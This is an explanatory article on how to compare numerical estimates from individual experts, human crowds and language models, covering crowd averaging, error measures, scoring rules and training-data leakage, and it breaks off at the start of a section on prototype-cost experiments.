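# Numerical Predictions by Language Models, Individual Experts and Human Crowds

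## Individual judges, crowds and language models as sources of estimates

Numerical estimation means putting a figure on a quantity that nobody has measured yet or that the person answering cannot look up. Builders estimate what a job will cost, and economists estimate next year's prices. A point estimate is a single figure with no range around it. The ground truth is the value used to judge the estimate, such as the amount on a paid bill or a reading on a kitchen scale. For a long time people made these estimates, alone or in groups, and later they also used statistical formulas. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce estimates too, and researchers have begun to ask models and people the same questions and compare both sets of answers with the ground truth.

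### Where the numbers come from

An expert who works alone (an individual judge) mostly reasons from cues. An estate agent pricing a house looks at the floor area, the street and the state of the roof, gives each some weight and settles on a figure. A standard way to describe this process in psychology is the lens model, which Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) use in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. In this model, the judge cannot observe the outcome directly, so they weight a set of cues and combine them into one judgment. A statistician can estimate the weights by fitting an equation to the judge's past judgments.

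People can also estimate a quantity by breaking it into parts. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Eiffel Tower in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Someone who doesn't know its height might picture a 100-storey building with floors about 3.5 metres apart and get 350 metres, which is close to the actual height. This is called Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

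A crowd estimate is the mean or median of many people's answers to the same question. If four people guess 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres for the tower, the median is halfway between the middle two, again 350. Groups can be more accurate when they discuss the question. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put 125 groups of four into online chatrooms, and the answers the groups agreed on had a normalised error of 0.72, against 1.18 for the plain average of the members' earlier answers. In a further experiment, groups told to break the problem into parts were more accurate than groups told to combine their initial guesses. The classic results on crowds, though, concern people who do not confer.

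A language model has learned from a vast amount of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a few digits), given the text so far. To answer a question, the software computes those probabilities, picks one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This random selection is the main reason why the same model gives different answers to the same question. Asked for the cost in dollars of a prototype drone, a model might put 40% on a figure that starts with a 2 and 25% on one that starts with a 3, and either could appear. Answers can diverge at more points when a model writes out its reasoning first, because an early line about the price of the motors, for example, affects the total. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the selection favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software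 always takes the most likely token and most of the variation disappears, but the resulting figure may not be at the centre of those the model would otherwise give.

A language model can use information from outside its training. In retrieval, a program searches a database for documents that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the prompt, the text the model receives, before the model answers. For example, a model estimating the cost of a device might receive the bills for the five most similar devices on record.

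Retrieval can also cause leakage, which occurs when the ground truth reaches the model through its training data, a search or a supplied database, so that an apparent estimate is partly recall. A model whose training text runs into 2026 has very probably seen the inflation figure for 2024 many times, so its "forecast" for that year is weak evidence of its forecasting skill. People can also look up answers. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) asked students to estimate facts online and excluded 21 who had clicked away from the browser window. They also checked that the errors did not cluster at exactly zero, as they would have if many students had looked up the answers. Nobody can monitor a model's training in quite that way, and guarding against leakage is a large part of making a comparison fair.

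### Why the average beats the typical member

Estimates can be wrong because of noise, which is scatter between estimates, and bias, which is error in the same direction across judges. Averaging reduces noise but not shared bias, and simple algebra shows how large the reduction is.

Call the truth θ, each person's guess x and the mean of all the guesses m. Every error splits into two parts: x − θ = (x − m) + (m − θ). Square both sides and average over the crowd. The cross term vanishes, because the distances from a mean always sum to zero, and the rest rearranges to

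(m − θ)² = average of (x − θ)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of a crowd's mean estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus the variance of those estimates. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, call this the diversity prediction theorem. Because variance cannot be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average individual squared error, and it is smaller whenever the estimates differ.

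Suppose five people guess the weight of a meal that the scale puts at 500 grams. Their mean guess is 520.

| Guess (g) | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | −80 | 6,400 | −100 | 10,000 |
| 460 | −40 | 1,600 | −60 | 3,600 |
| 510 | +10 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| 570 | +70 | 4,900 | +50 | 2,500 |
| 640 | +140 | 19,600 | +120 | 14,400 |
| Average | +20 | 6,520 | 0 | 6,120 |

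The crowd misses by 20 grams, and 20 squared is 400, which is 6,520 minus 6,120. One of the five, the person who said 510, did better than the crowd, but nothing identified that person beforehand as the better judge.

Now suppose something about the setting, such as the shape of the bowl, leads all five people to add 100 grams to their guesses. The guesses differ from one another as much as before, so the variance is still 6,120. The mean is now 620 grams and its squared error is 14,400, while the average individual squared error has risen to 20,520. The crowd's squared error is still lower than the individual average, but its estimate is 120 grams too high.

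Adding judges does not remove a bias they share. If judges are drawn at random from a large population, the expected squared error of the mean of T judges is the variance of individual estimates divided by T, plus the square of the shared bias. With the variance from the example and a shared bias of 20 grams, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls from 81 grams for one judge to 32 for ten and 21 for a hundred. With a shared bias of 120 grams, it falls from 143 grams for one judge to 120 for a hundred, and more judges would barely reduce it further.

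*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) distinguishes two claims made for crowds, that their estimate is close to the truth and that it beats most of the participants. A crowd can beat most of its members and still be far from the truth. There is broad evidence for the second, weaker claim. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* covers 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, with more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people. It finds that the crowd did better than its average member across all questions taken together, though there was wide variation within that overall result.

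### Galton's ox and the choice of average

The founding example of crowd estimation is a weight-guessing contest at a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) discarded 13 cards as defective or illegible and ranked the guesses on the other 787. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

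Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had noticed that the numbers in his draft were inconsistent and corrected the wrong one. The mean guess, which he left out of the article and reported later in a letter, was also 1,197 pounds, so it had no error. By the identity above, the average individual squared error therefore equaled the variance of the guesses. Their standard deviation was about 62 pounds, so a typical competitor missed by around 5%.

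An exact hit in a single contest depends partly on luck and partly on who was guessing. Galton mentioned the butchers and farmers among the competitors but compared the average competitor to an average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the great majority of competitors in such contests, which were popular in Cornwall, were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle and judged their weight for a living. If so, the ox contest is an example of averaging many experts' guesses, and is weaker evidence of how accurate a crowd of amateurs would be.

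Galton preferred the median because it is the one value that no majority would call too high or too low. It is also less sensitive to extreme guesses, since a guess of ten million moves it no more than any other guess above the middle. At Plymouth the mean happened to be more accurate, because the guesses spread further below the median of 1,208 than above it, which pulled the mean down to the true weight.

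Estimates of large and unfamiliar quantities usually have a long tail of high guesses, and their mean can be far from the true value. Van Dolder and van den Assem studied 1.2 million entries from a Dutch casino chain's yearly contest, which offered €100,000 for the closest guess at the number of small objects in a giant champagne glass. Guesses of this kind cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit.

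| Year | True count | Arithmetic mean of guesses | Geometric mean of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12,564 | 74,936 | 10,168 |
| 2014 | 23,363 | 104,209 | 15,986 |
| 2015 | 22,186 | 224,278 | 41,278 |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the true value than only 10 to 14% of the individual guesses. This is consistent with the identity, because a few enormous guesses can raise the average squared error above the mean's squared error even when almost every individual guess is closer than the mean.

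The geometric mean handles this better. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting back. If one person guesses half the true value and another guesses double, their geometric mean is exactly right, whereas their arithmetic mean is 25% too high. The geometric mean beat 90% of the individual guesses in 2013 and 84% in 2014. In 2015 it was 86% too high and beat only about half, because the crowd as a whole had overestimated and no type of average corrects a shared bias.

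For the four Eiffel Tower guesses, the arithmetic mean is 400 metres, the median 350 and the geometric mean 299. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine judgments, concludes that the median does better overall than averaging, though it also has weaknesses. Researchers have to choose the rule before they know the true value, because choosing afterwards would let them make a crowd look more or less accurate.

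### Two guesses from one person

If averaging different people's guesses helps because the guesses differ, averaging two different guesses from one person should give some of the same gain. Vul and Pashler (2008) tested this with eight general-knowledge questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. After answering all eight, participants were asked without warning for a second, different guess to each. The average of the two guesses had a mean squared error of 508, lower than the 555 for the first guess and the 638 for the second. A separate group made its second guess three weeks later and gained more from averaging, with error falling from 542 for the first guess to 447 for the average.

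*Measuring the crowd within again*, a preregistered replication with 471 students, confirmed the main effect. Averaging each student's two guesses cut the squared error from 589 to 541. It is less clear whether waiting between guesses helps. In the replication, averaging reduced the error by 50 points after a three-week gap and by 48 with no gap, which is about the same. In the much larger casino data, averaging lowered the squared error by 16 to 18% when a player submitted both guesses at the same moment, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. But the players chose their own timing, so the delay may not have caused the larger reduction.

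These gains are small compared with the gain from adding a second person. Van Dolder and van den Assem calculate that averaging ten guesses from one player was, in expectation, worse than averaging one guess each from two players. To explain this, they split each error into a bias shared by the whole population, a personal bias, and random noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging repeated guesses from one person cancels only the noise, while averaging guesses from different people also cancels the personal biases. After removing the effect of learning between guesses, the personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise, so an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be worth about as much as single guesses from one and a half people. Many answers from one language model seem more like repeated guesses from one person than like guesses from a crowd, but experiments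 are needed to determine how far the analogy holds.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple equations long before language models existed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces this comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

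In a 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with those of experts. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as the expert. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reported on 136 such studies in medicine, psychology, hiring, criminal justice and other fields. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8. A clear difference was roughly 60% correct against 50%. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and neither training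 nor experience made much difference to how well the experts did. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more.

The average margin was modest, at about 10% in the full version of the same meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). It is larger in some fields. Kuncel and colleagues pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions and found that, for job performance, a formula improved prediction by more than 50% over experts who combined the same kind of information in their heads.

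Noise explains a good part of this. An equation fitted to an expert's own past judgments usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does. The equation contains no knowledge beyond the expert's, but it applies the same weights every time, whereas the expert gives school grades more weight for one candidate than for another. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, these departures from consistent weighting add almost no insight.

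Given this literature, it should be no surprise when a formula beats an expert at a numerical judgement that recurs many times. But many of the outcomes studied were categories, such as a diagnosis or a parole violation, rather than quantities. Most studies also compared experts with formulas without testing the two together, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls a missed opportunity. And a formula needs records of past cases, with the same cues and the outcome recorded for each. Such records usually don't exist for a device that nobody has built before, so experts have made those estimates by default.

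## Scoring estimates against a measured value

Deciding whether an engineer or a language model is better at pricing a new device requires combining each one's errors into a score. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the two differently on the same errors.

### Four measures of error

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate what three devices will cost to build, and the paid bills later come to $50, $200 and $1,000.

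| Paid bill | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | $45 |
| $200 | $300 | $180 |
| $1,000 | $1,050 | $700 |

The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average miss in dollars, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low. The root mean square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. Percentage error is the miss divided by the true value. Log-ratio error is the absolute value of ln(estimate ÷ truth). It depends only on the factor by which the estimate is off, so estimates of double the truth and half the truth both have an error of 0.69.

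| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | $67 | $108 |
| RMSE | $71 | $174 |
| Mean percentage error | 52% | 17% |
| Mean log-ratio error | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Ana's estimates are closer in dollars, but Ben's are closer in proportion. Ben's dollar error comes almost entirely from the $1,000 device, and most of Ana's percentage error comes from the $50 one. A company that has to budget for all three devices would probably prefer Ana's estimates, because her total is $200 too high and Ben's is $325 too low. A workshop that quotes prices for many small jobs would prefer Ben's.

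MAE and RMSE can also rank judges differently. A judge who misses by 10, 10 and 100 has an MAE of 40 and an RMSE of about 58, while a judge who misses by 50 every time has 50 on both. The first judge is therefore better by MAE but worse by RMSE. Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that neither measure is better in general. RMSE suits errors that follow a bell curve, and MAE suits errors with a sharper peak and longer tails, where a few big misses are normal.

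When the items differ greatly in size, a few of them can largely determine the result of an RMSE comparison. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a forecasting competition in which five of the 1,001 data series largely determined the RMSE ranking of methods. RMSE rankings of the same methods correlated only weakly across different subsets of series, at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.50 for mean percentage error.

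Percentage error favors low estimates. If a device costs $100, estimates of $20 and $500 are both off by a factor of five, but the first has an error of 80% and the second an error of 400%. When a quantity cannot be negative, an underestimate can be at most 100% off, while an overestimate can be off by any amount. A judge who answers "$1" for every item in a set where everything costs more than that is therefore never more than 100% off, and may beat an honest judge who is sometimes far too high. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that choosing between prediction methods by mean percentage error systematically favors methods that predict too low. He recommends the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value instead, which is 1.61 in size for both the $20 and the $500 estimate.

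*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that log-ratio error is close to percentage error when the estimate is close to the truth, so the choice between them hardly matters for small misses. For example, an estimate 10% too high has a log-ratio error of 0.095. But the log scale gives a $1 bracket estimated at $2 the same weight as a $1,000 motor estimated at $2,000, which is rarely what the person paying wants. Neither measure works when the true value is zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* avoids this problem by dividing each error by the average error of a simple benchmark method.

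### Which number the judge should give

When a judge is uncertain about a value, the best single number to report depends on how the estimate will be scored, even if the judge's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an engineer thinks a device is equally likely to cost $100, $200 or $600. Under squared error, the engineer's best answer is the mean, $300. Under absolute error, it is the median, $200. Under percentage error, it is $100, because a miss of a given size counts for more when the true cost is small. Some scorers divide by the estimate instead of the true cost, which makes $600 the best answer.

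Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, derives these results in general and simulates a case in which ignoring them gives the better forecaster a worse score. A "statistician" who knew exactly how a volatile price was generated reported its mean every day, while a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a far lower percentage error. Reporting medians would have lowered the statistician's mean absolute error to 0.86.

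Gneiting recommends either telling judges the scoring measure in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a measure that fits it. Asking for a "best estimate" does neither. Some people respond with the middle of their range and others with the most likely value, and a language model's reply to the same words is just as hard to interpret. Asking people for a median and the model for a "realistic figure" gives them different tasks.

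### A crowd gain produced by the scoring

RMSE is never below MAE, because the squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors, and a variance cannot be negative. For misses of 10, 10 and 100, the MAE is 40 and the squared RMSE is 1,600 + 1,800 = 3,400, so the RMSE is about 58. The two measures are equal only when every miss has the same size. According to an article in Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, RMSE reaches its upper limit of √n times the MAE when all the error is in one of the n items. For misses of 0, 0 and 120, the MAE is also 40, but the RMSE is about 69.

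Scoring individuals by one error measure and the group by another can create a difference in accuracy where none exists. Suppose three people give identical estimates for three devices, with errors of 10, 10 and 100. Their average is the same as each person's own answer, so averaging gains nothing. But if a researcher reports a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 58 for the individuals and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 40 for the group, the group's error seems 31% lower. Swapping the measures would make the group look worse than its members. The same problem arises when someone compares a human RMSE from an old paper with a model's MAE.

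The order of averaging and scoring also matters. Scoring each person's answer and then averaging the scores measures a typical individual, while averaging the answers and then scoring the result measures the crowd. Someone who averages the answers first and calls the result "human performance" has compared the model with a crowd.

### Bias, noise and slope

Researchers have to separate bias from noise to find out whether more judges or more answers would help, because they can't tell from a single error figure.

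A common calculation is to average the signed errors over all items. Ana's errors are +50, +100 and +50, so her estimates are $67 too high on average. Her mean squared error of 5,000 is the sum of 4,444, the square of this average error, and 556 from the variation of her errors around it. If she subtracted $67 from each estimate, her RMSE would drop from $71 to $24. She could fairly claim that improvement only if she calculated the correction from other devices, because she did not know these three bills when she made her estimates.

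A model's average signed error can be near zero even when its answers for each item are heavily biased. Suppose a model answers 100 times about each of two devices, which cost $100 and $500. Its answers average $160 for the cheaper device and $440 for the more expensive one. The average signed error is zero because +60 and −60 cancel, but the average answer for each device is off by $60. So researchers need to average the repeated answers for each item before they look for bias.

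The model in this example overestimated the cost of the cheap device and underestimated the cost of the expensive one. One way to measure this compression is to fit a line to the answers plotted against the true costs. Here the answers rise by $280 while the true cost rises by $400, so the slope of predictions on outcomes is 0.7. A slope below 1 is often not a fault, though it can look as if the judge is avoiding extreme answers.

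Suppose a judge estimates the weights of four meals, which are 200, 400, 600 and 800 grams. The lighter two are on small plates and the heavier two on large plates. The judge can see only the plates, but knows that meals on small plates average 300 grams and meals on large plates average 700. The best possible predictions are then 300, 300, 700 and 700, yet the slope of these predictions on the true weights is 0.8. If the line is fitted with the true weights on the vertical axis and the predictions on the horizontal, the slope is exactly 1, because the meals predicted to weigh 300 grams average 300 and those predicted to weigh 700 average 700.

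Noise alone can lower the slope of the true values on the estimates. For example, four meals weigh 300, 300, 700 and 700 grams, and a noisy kitchen scale shows 200, 400, 600 and 800. The readings have a slope of 1 on the true weights, so the scale doesn't compress them, but the true weights have a slope of 0.8 on the readings. Averaging many readings of each meal would bring the second slope to 1 as well. Comparing one person with a model crowd (the mean or median of many model answers) on this slope therefore mixes up noise with compression.

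Of the two lines, the one with outcomes on the vertical axis is usually more useful to someone using an estimate, because it gives the outcome to expect for that estimate. Economists have used it to check forecasts since Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969). For unbiased forecasts, the line should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one, conditions that *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) tests jointly on surveys of forecasters. In *How to evaluate models*, Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008) also argue for putting outcomes on the vertical axis. They warn that people take the two versions to be interchangeable because they share the same r², although their slopes differ.

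Real compression is visible in the slope of this line. If the judge with the plates had answered 400, 400, 600 and 600, the slope of outcomes on predictions would be 2, and anyone using the answers could improve them by doubling each answer's distance from 500.

### Scoring ranges and whole distributions

Many studies ask for a range as well as a point estimate. One check on these ranges is coverage, the share that contain the true value, which should be about 80% for ranges that the judge calls 80% intervals. But a judge can easily game coverage, for example by giving eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones to reach exactly 80%.

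The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, deals with this by charging for width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, and a true value y,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

A lower interval score is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, and each unit by which the measured value falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score.

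| 80% interval | Width | Miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 to $260 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| $200 to $220 | 20 | 10 | 20 + 100 = 120 |
| $50 to $450 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The multiplier of 2/α leads judges who want the lowest expected score to leave a chance of α/2 on each side of the interval, which is 10% for an 80% interval. Raising the upper end by one dollar always adds one point to the score, but it removes 2/α points if the truth lies above that end. The two effects balance on average when the chance of the truth lying above the upper end is α/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. The interval score is therefore proper, meaning that judges expect to do best by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls a score strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation.

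When a judge gives a whole probability distribution, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the probability the judge gives to values up to x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the true value and 1 from there on. It's the squared gap between the judge's cumulative curve and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the truth, added up along the whole scale. Suppose a judge thinks a device is equally likely to cost $200, $240 or $300, and it costs $250. F is 1/3 between 200 and 240 and 2/3 between 240 and 300. The score is (1/3)² × 40 + (2/3)² × 10 + (1/3)² × 50, which comes to 14.4.

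The CRPS is still in dollars, and for a judge who gives a single figure it equals the absolute error. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes it as a generalisation of absolute error. Someone who had said only "$240" would score 10, a little better than the judge with the distribution. Had the device cost $400, the single figure would score 160 and the distribution 131. Expressing uncertainty makes a judge's score slightly worse when the central guess is good and improves it by more when the guess is bad. The paper also covers the weighted interval score, which combines the median and several intervals to approximate the CRPS, for judges who give ranges instead of full curves.

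The CRPS for a list of answers also equals their average distance from the truth minus half their average distance from one another (counting each answer's zero distance from itself). For 200, 240 and 300, that is 36.7 − 22.2, or 14.4 again. Researchers can use this formula to score 50 answers from one model, or from 50 people, as if they were a distribution. But the spread of a model's repeated answers comes from random token selection, and it may be much narrower than the range the model would give if asked for one.

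### When the truth is uncertain

All these scores treat the ground truth as exact, which it never quite is. If its errors are independent of the judges' errors, they add to every judge's squared error. Suppose two judges have true RMSEs of 30 and 60 grams, and the reference weights have an RMSE of 40 grams. The judges' measured RMSEs will be 50 and 72 grams, and even a perfect judge's would be 40. The better judge still has the lower score, but an error that is really half as large now looks only about 30% smaller, and in a small study the difference could easily vanish.

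Errors in the measured value are worse when a judge shares them, because they make that judge look more accurate. If a laboratory calculates a meal's calories from a standard food table, and a model has learned the same table, their figures will agree even where the table is wrong.

Agencies and companies also revise economic figures after publishing them. Zarnowitz (1979), in *Information, Measurement, and Prediction in Economics*, notes that economic data contain various errors, which carry over into people's expectations and forecasts. A forecaster who tried to predict the first published figure can look wrong when scored against a later revision. In 2002, the energy company Enron changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001, and many databases no longer carry the original values. Researchers need to decide which version to use before they score forecasts.

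Sometimes the value treated as the truth is a target rather than a measurement. For example, a design document may specify a battery life of 10 hours when the finished device runs for 7. If an engineer estimates 7.5 hours and a model estimates 9.8, the model is closer to the document's figure (off by 0.2 hours versus 2.5), but the engineer is closer to the measured battery life (off by 0.5 hours versus 2.8). The model may only have been good at guessing the numbers in design documents, which tend to be round and optimistic.

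Ambiguous questions cause similar problems. "Cost" may or may not include labour, tax, shipping and broken parts. A drone's "range" may mean how far it can fly one way or how far it can go and still return, which is half as far. When people in a crowd read such a question differently, their errors partly cancel, but a model that misreads it the same way every time has a constant bias, even if its knowledge of drones is good.

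Even when the metric is clear, judges may imagine a different use of a device from the one tested. Asked how long a portable sensor will run on one charge, an engineer who imagines it transmitting all day might say 6 hours, and one who imagines a reading every ten minutes might say 60. Both could be right for the use they imagined. If the testers run the sensor continuously and measure 6 hours, the second engineer's estimate is ten times too high, but the error comes from a wrong guess about the test and does not measure skill in estimating. Writing the question as a measuring procedure, with the setting, load and stopping point, and giving every judge the same text avoids this problem.

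Some benchmarks deliberately score estimates against approximate answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) scores models' intervals for Fermi questions against answers rounded to a power of ten, so a recorded answer of 1,000 could stand for anything from about 300 to about 3,000. With answers this rough, a benchmark can identify a judge who is off by a factor of a hundred, but it can't show which of two judges is more accurate when both are within a factor of two.

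### Matching the number of answers and the information

A single model answer should be compared with single answers from people, by scoring each person separately and then averaging the scores. The median of 20 model answers should be compared with the median of 20 people's answers, ideally over many random groups of 20 so that one lucky group does not decide the result. Comparing 20 model answers with one expert gives only the model the benefit of averaging, and comparing one model answer with a crowd gives that benefit only to the crowd. An unequal comparison can still be useful when the question is about cost, for example to someone choosing between a hundred cheap answers and one expensive consultant.

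Choosing which prompts or experts to compare after seeing the measured value is a subtler way to bias the result. If a researcher tries ten equally good prompts, one will look best by luck, and reporting only that one overstates the model's accuracy. Picking the best of ten experts overstates the experts' accuracy in the same way. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) lists fixing the criteria in advance and collecting a large sample of errors among the commonly accepted principles.

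The model and the expert also need the same information. If the model's prompt includes the bills for five similar devices, the expert should have those bills too. If the expert can handle the prototype, the model needs at least photographs of it. One side may also have seen the other's estimates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that forecasting questions often come from public websites where people have already posted forecasts. A model whose forecasts match theirs may therefore have copied them.

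Every comparison should include a simple statistical baseline, because both people and models can do worse than one. For device costs, the baseline might be the median bill for past devices of the same type, and for inflation, last year's rate. Armstrong and Collopy propose dividing a method's error by the error of a no-change forecast. If the judge misses by 20 and the baseline by 40, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the judge did worse than the baseline. The baseline must not use the answers being predicted, so the average of the bills in the test would not qualify.

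Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure a language model's accuracy by how many real cases a baseline statistical model must be trained on to predict equally well. They call this number the language model's equivalent sample size. In their survey data it ranged from about 20 cases for predicting hourly wages to about 600 for home ownership. A company with 50 comparable past projects could use such a figure to decide whether to consult its own records or a chatbot.

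### Counting items, not answers

A study that collects 100 model answers on each of 10 devices has far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because answers about the same device tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors on one device have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for clustered samples divides the 1,000 answers by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 20 independent answers. A test that treats every answer as independent gives a margin of error about seven times too small, so even small differences will often look significant.

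Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating one number per item, such as the person's error minus the model's error, and testing those numbers. They can also use a bootstrap, in which a program draws items at random with replacement, recalculates the result, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of results. The program has to draw each item with all its answers. If items come in groups, such as ten devices from one workshop or twelve monthly figures from one inflation surge, it should draw whole groups. Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for comparing forecasting methods has no widely accepted version for forecasts that depend on one another across places or series, so comparisons of such forecasts are best read cautiously.

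The number of items needed to rank methods reliably depends on the measure. In Armstrong and Collopy's data, counting how often a method beat a no-change forecast gave fairly stable rankings with 18 series. By their calculation, RMSE would need 170 series to reach the same statistical significance.

### Checking for leakage

The surest protection against leakage is to collect the estimates before the true value exists. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but note that it can take months or years. For quantities such as the weight of a meal or the amount of a bill, a good substitute is to make sure that nobody has published the measured value, including in a database the model can search. Researchers can also check whether answers are exactly right too often, as they do with students who may have looked things up.

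Keeping the answer from the model is much harder with past events. In a backtest, the researcher asks the model to forecast from some earlier date and scores it against an outcome that has already happened. Telling the model to ignore everything after that date does not work because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models cannot reliably judge the date of what they know. Restricting a search engine to old pages can still reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize among pages from before the announcement and found a page dated January 2024 that highlighted the prize awarded in October.

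The published training cutoff is a rough guide to how recent a model's knowledge is. Developers state it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and some later material can enter the model after the main training. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a presidential meeting held that month, though it may have guessed, because people were already discussing the visit in October. The release date is a firmer limit, as long as the model cannot search and its developer does not update its instructions.

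A question can reveal its own answer. If someone asks in 2025 whether a person born in 1926 lived to be 100, and the asker already knows the answer, it must be no, because the person could not have turned 100 before 2026.

Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They ran it on five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no leak was possible, and four of the five failed. A model legitimately has more information about the period just before its cutoff, so it forecasts the months right after the cutoff better than later ones. The resulting decline in scores looks the same as a leak. Similar scores before and after the cutoff therefore do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

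Under squared error, a partial leak of the answer distorts a score more than its size suggests. Suppose a model's estimate would miss by $40 without the leak, and a half-remembered report moves it halfway to the true value. The miss falls to $20, but the squared error falls from 1,600 to 400, which is 75% of the gain from knowing the exact answer.

Zhang and Stadie recommend two better checks. If the training cutoff is known, a researcher can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since knowledge fades gradually while memorised answers stop at the cutoff. Otherwise, the researcher can run the same questions on a second model that cannot have seen the answers, and attribute to leakage any difference in how the two models' performance changes over time. This works only if the two models' performance would change in the same way without leakage. If the second model is too weak, the leak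 will look larger than it is.

### A short checklist

- Define the quantity as a measuring procedure, and give people and the model the same text.
- Score against a measured value. If it is a target, an approximation or a figure that may be revised, say so and estimate its error.
- Choose the error measure before seeing the results, and ask for the mean or the median to match it.
- Score individuals, crowds and models with the same measure.
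- Compare one answer with one person, or N answers with N people.
- Give both sides the same documents, pictures and search tools.
- Include a simple baseline that has not seen the answers.
- Report bias for each item as well as overall, and fit outcomes on predictions before calling an estimator compressed.
- Score ranges for width as well as coverage.
- Calculate the margin of error over items.
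- Collect estimates before the truth is available, or test for leakage with a known cutoff or a clean control model.

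## Experiments on the cost and performance of prototypes

Engineers usually have to build a new device to find out what it will cost and how well it will work. In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong and Camburn (2026) tested whether a language model could estimate cost and performance from a sketch. They showed 12 designs to 30 professionals and to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and compared the answers with figures from each design's documentation. The model's estimates were much closer than the people's, and closer still when it could search a database of hobby projects. However, the documented figures, the database and the scoring all have problems, so it is harder to say how much of the model's advantage comes from better estimating.

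### The judges and the designs

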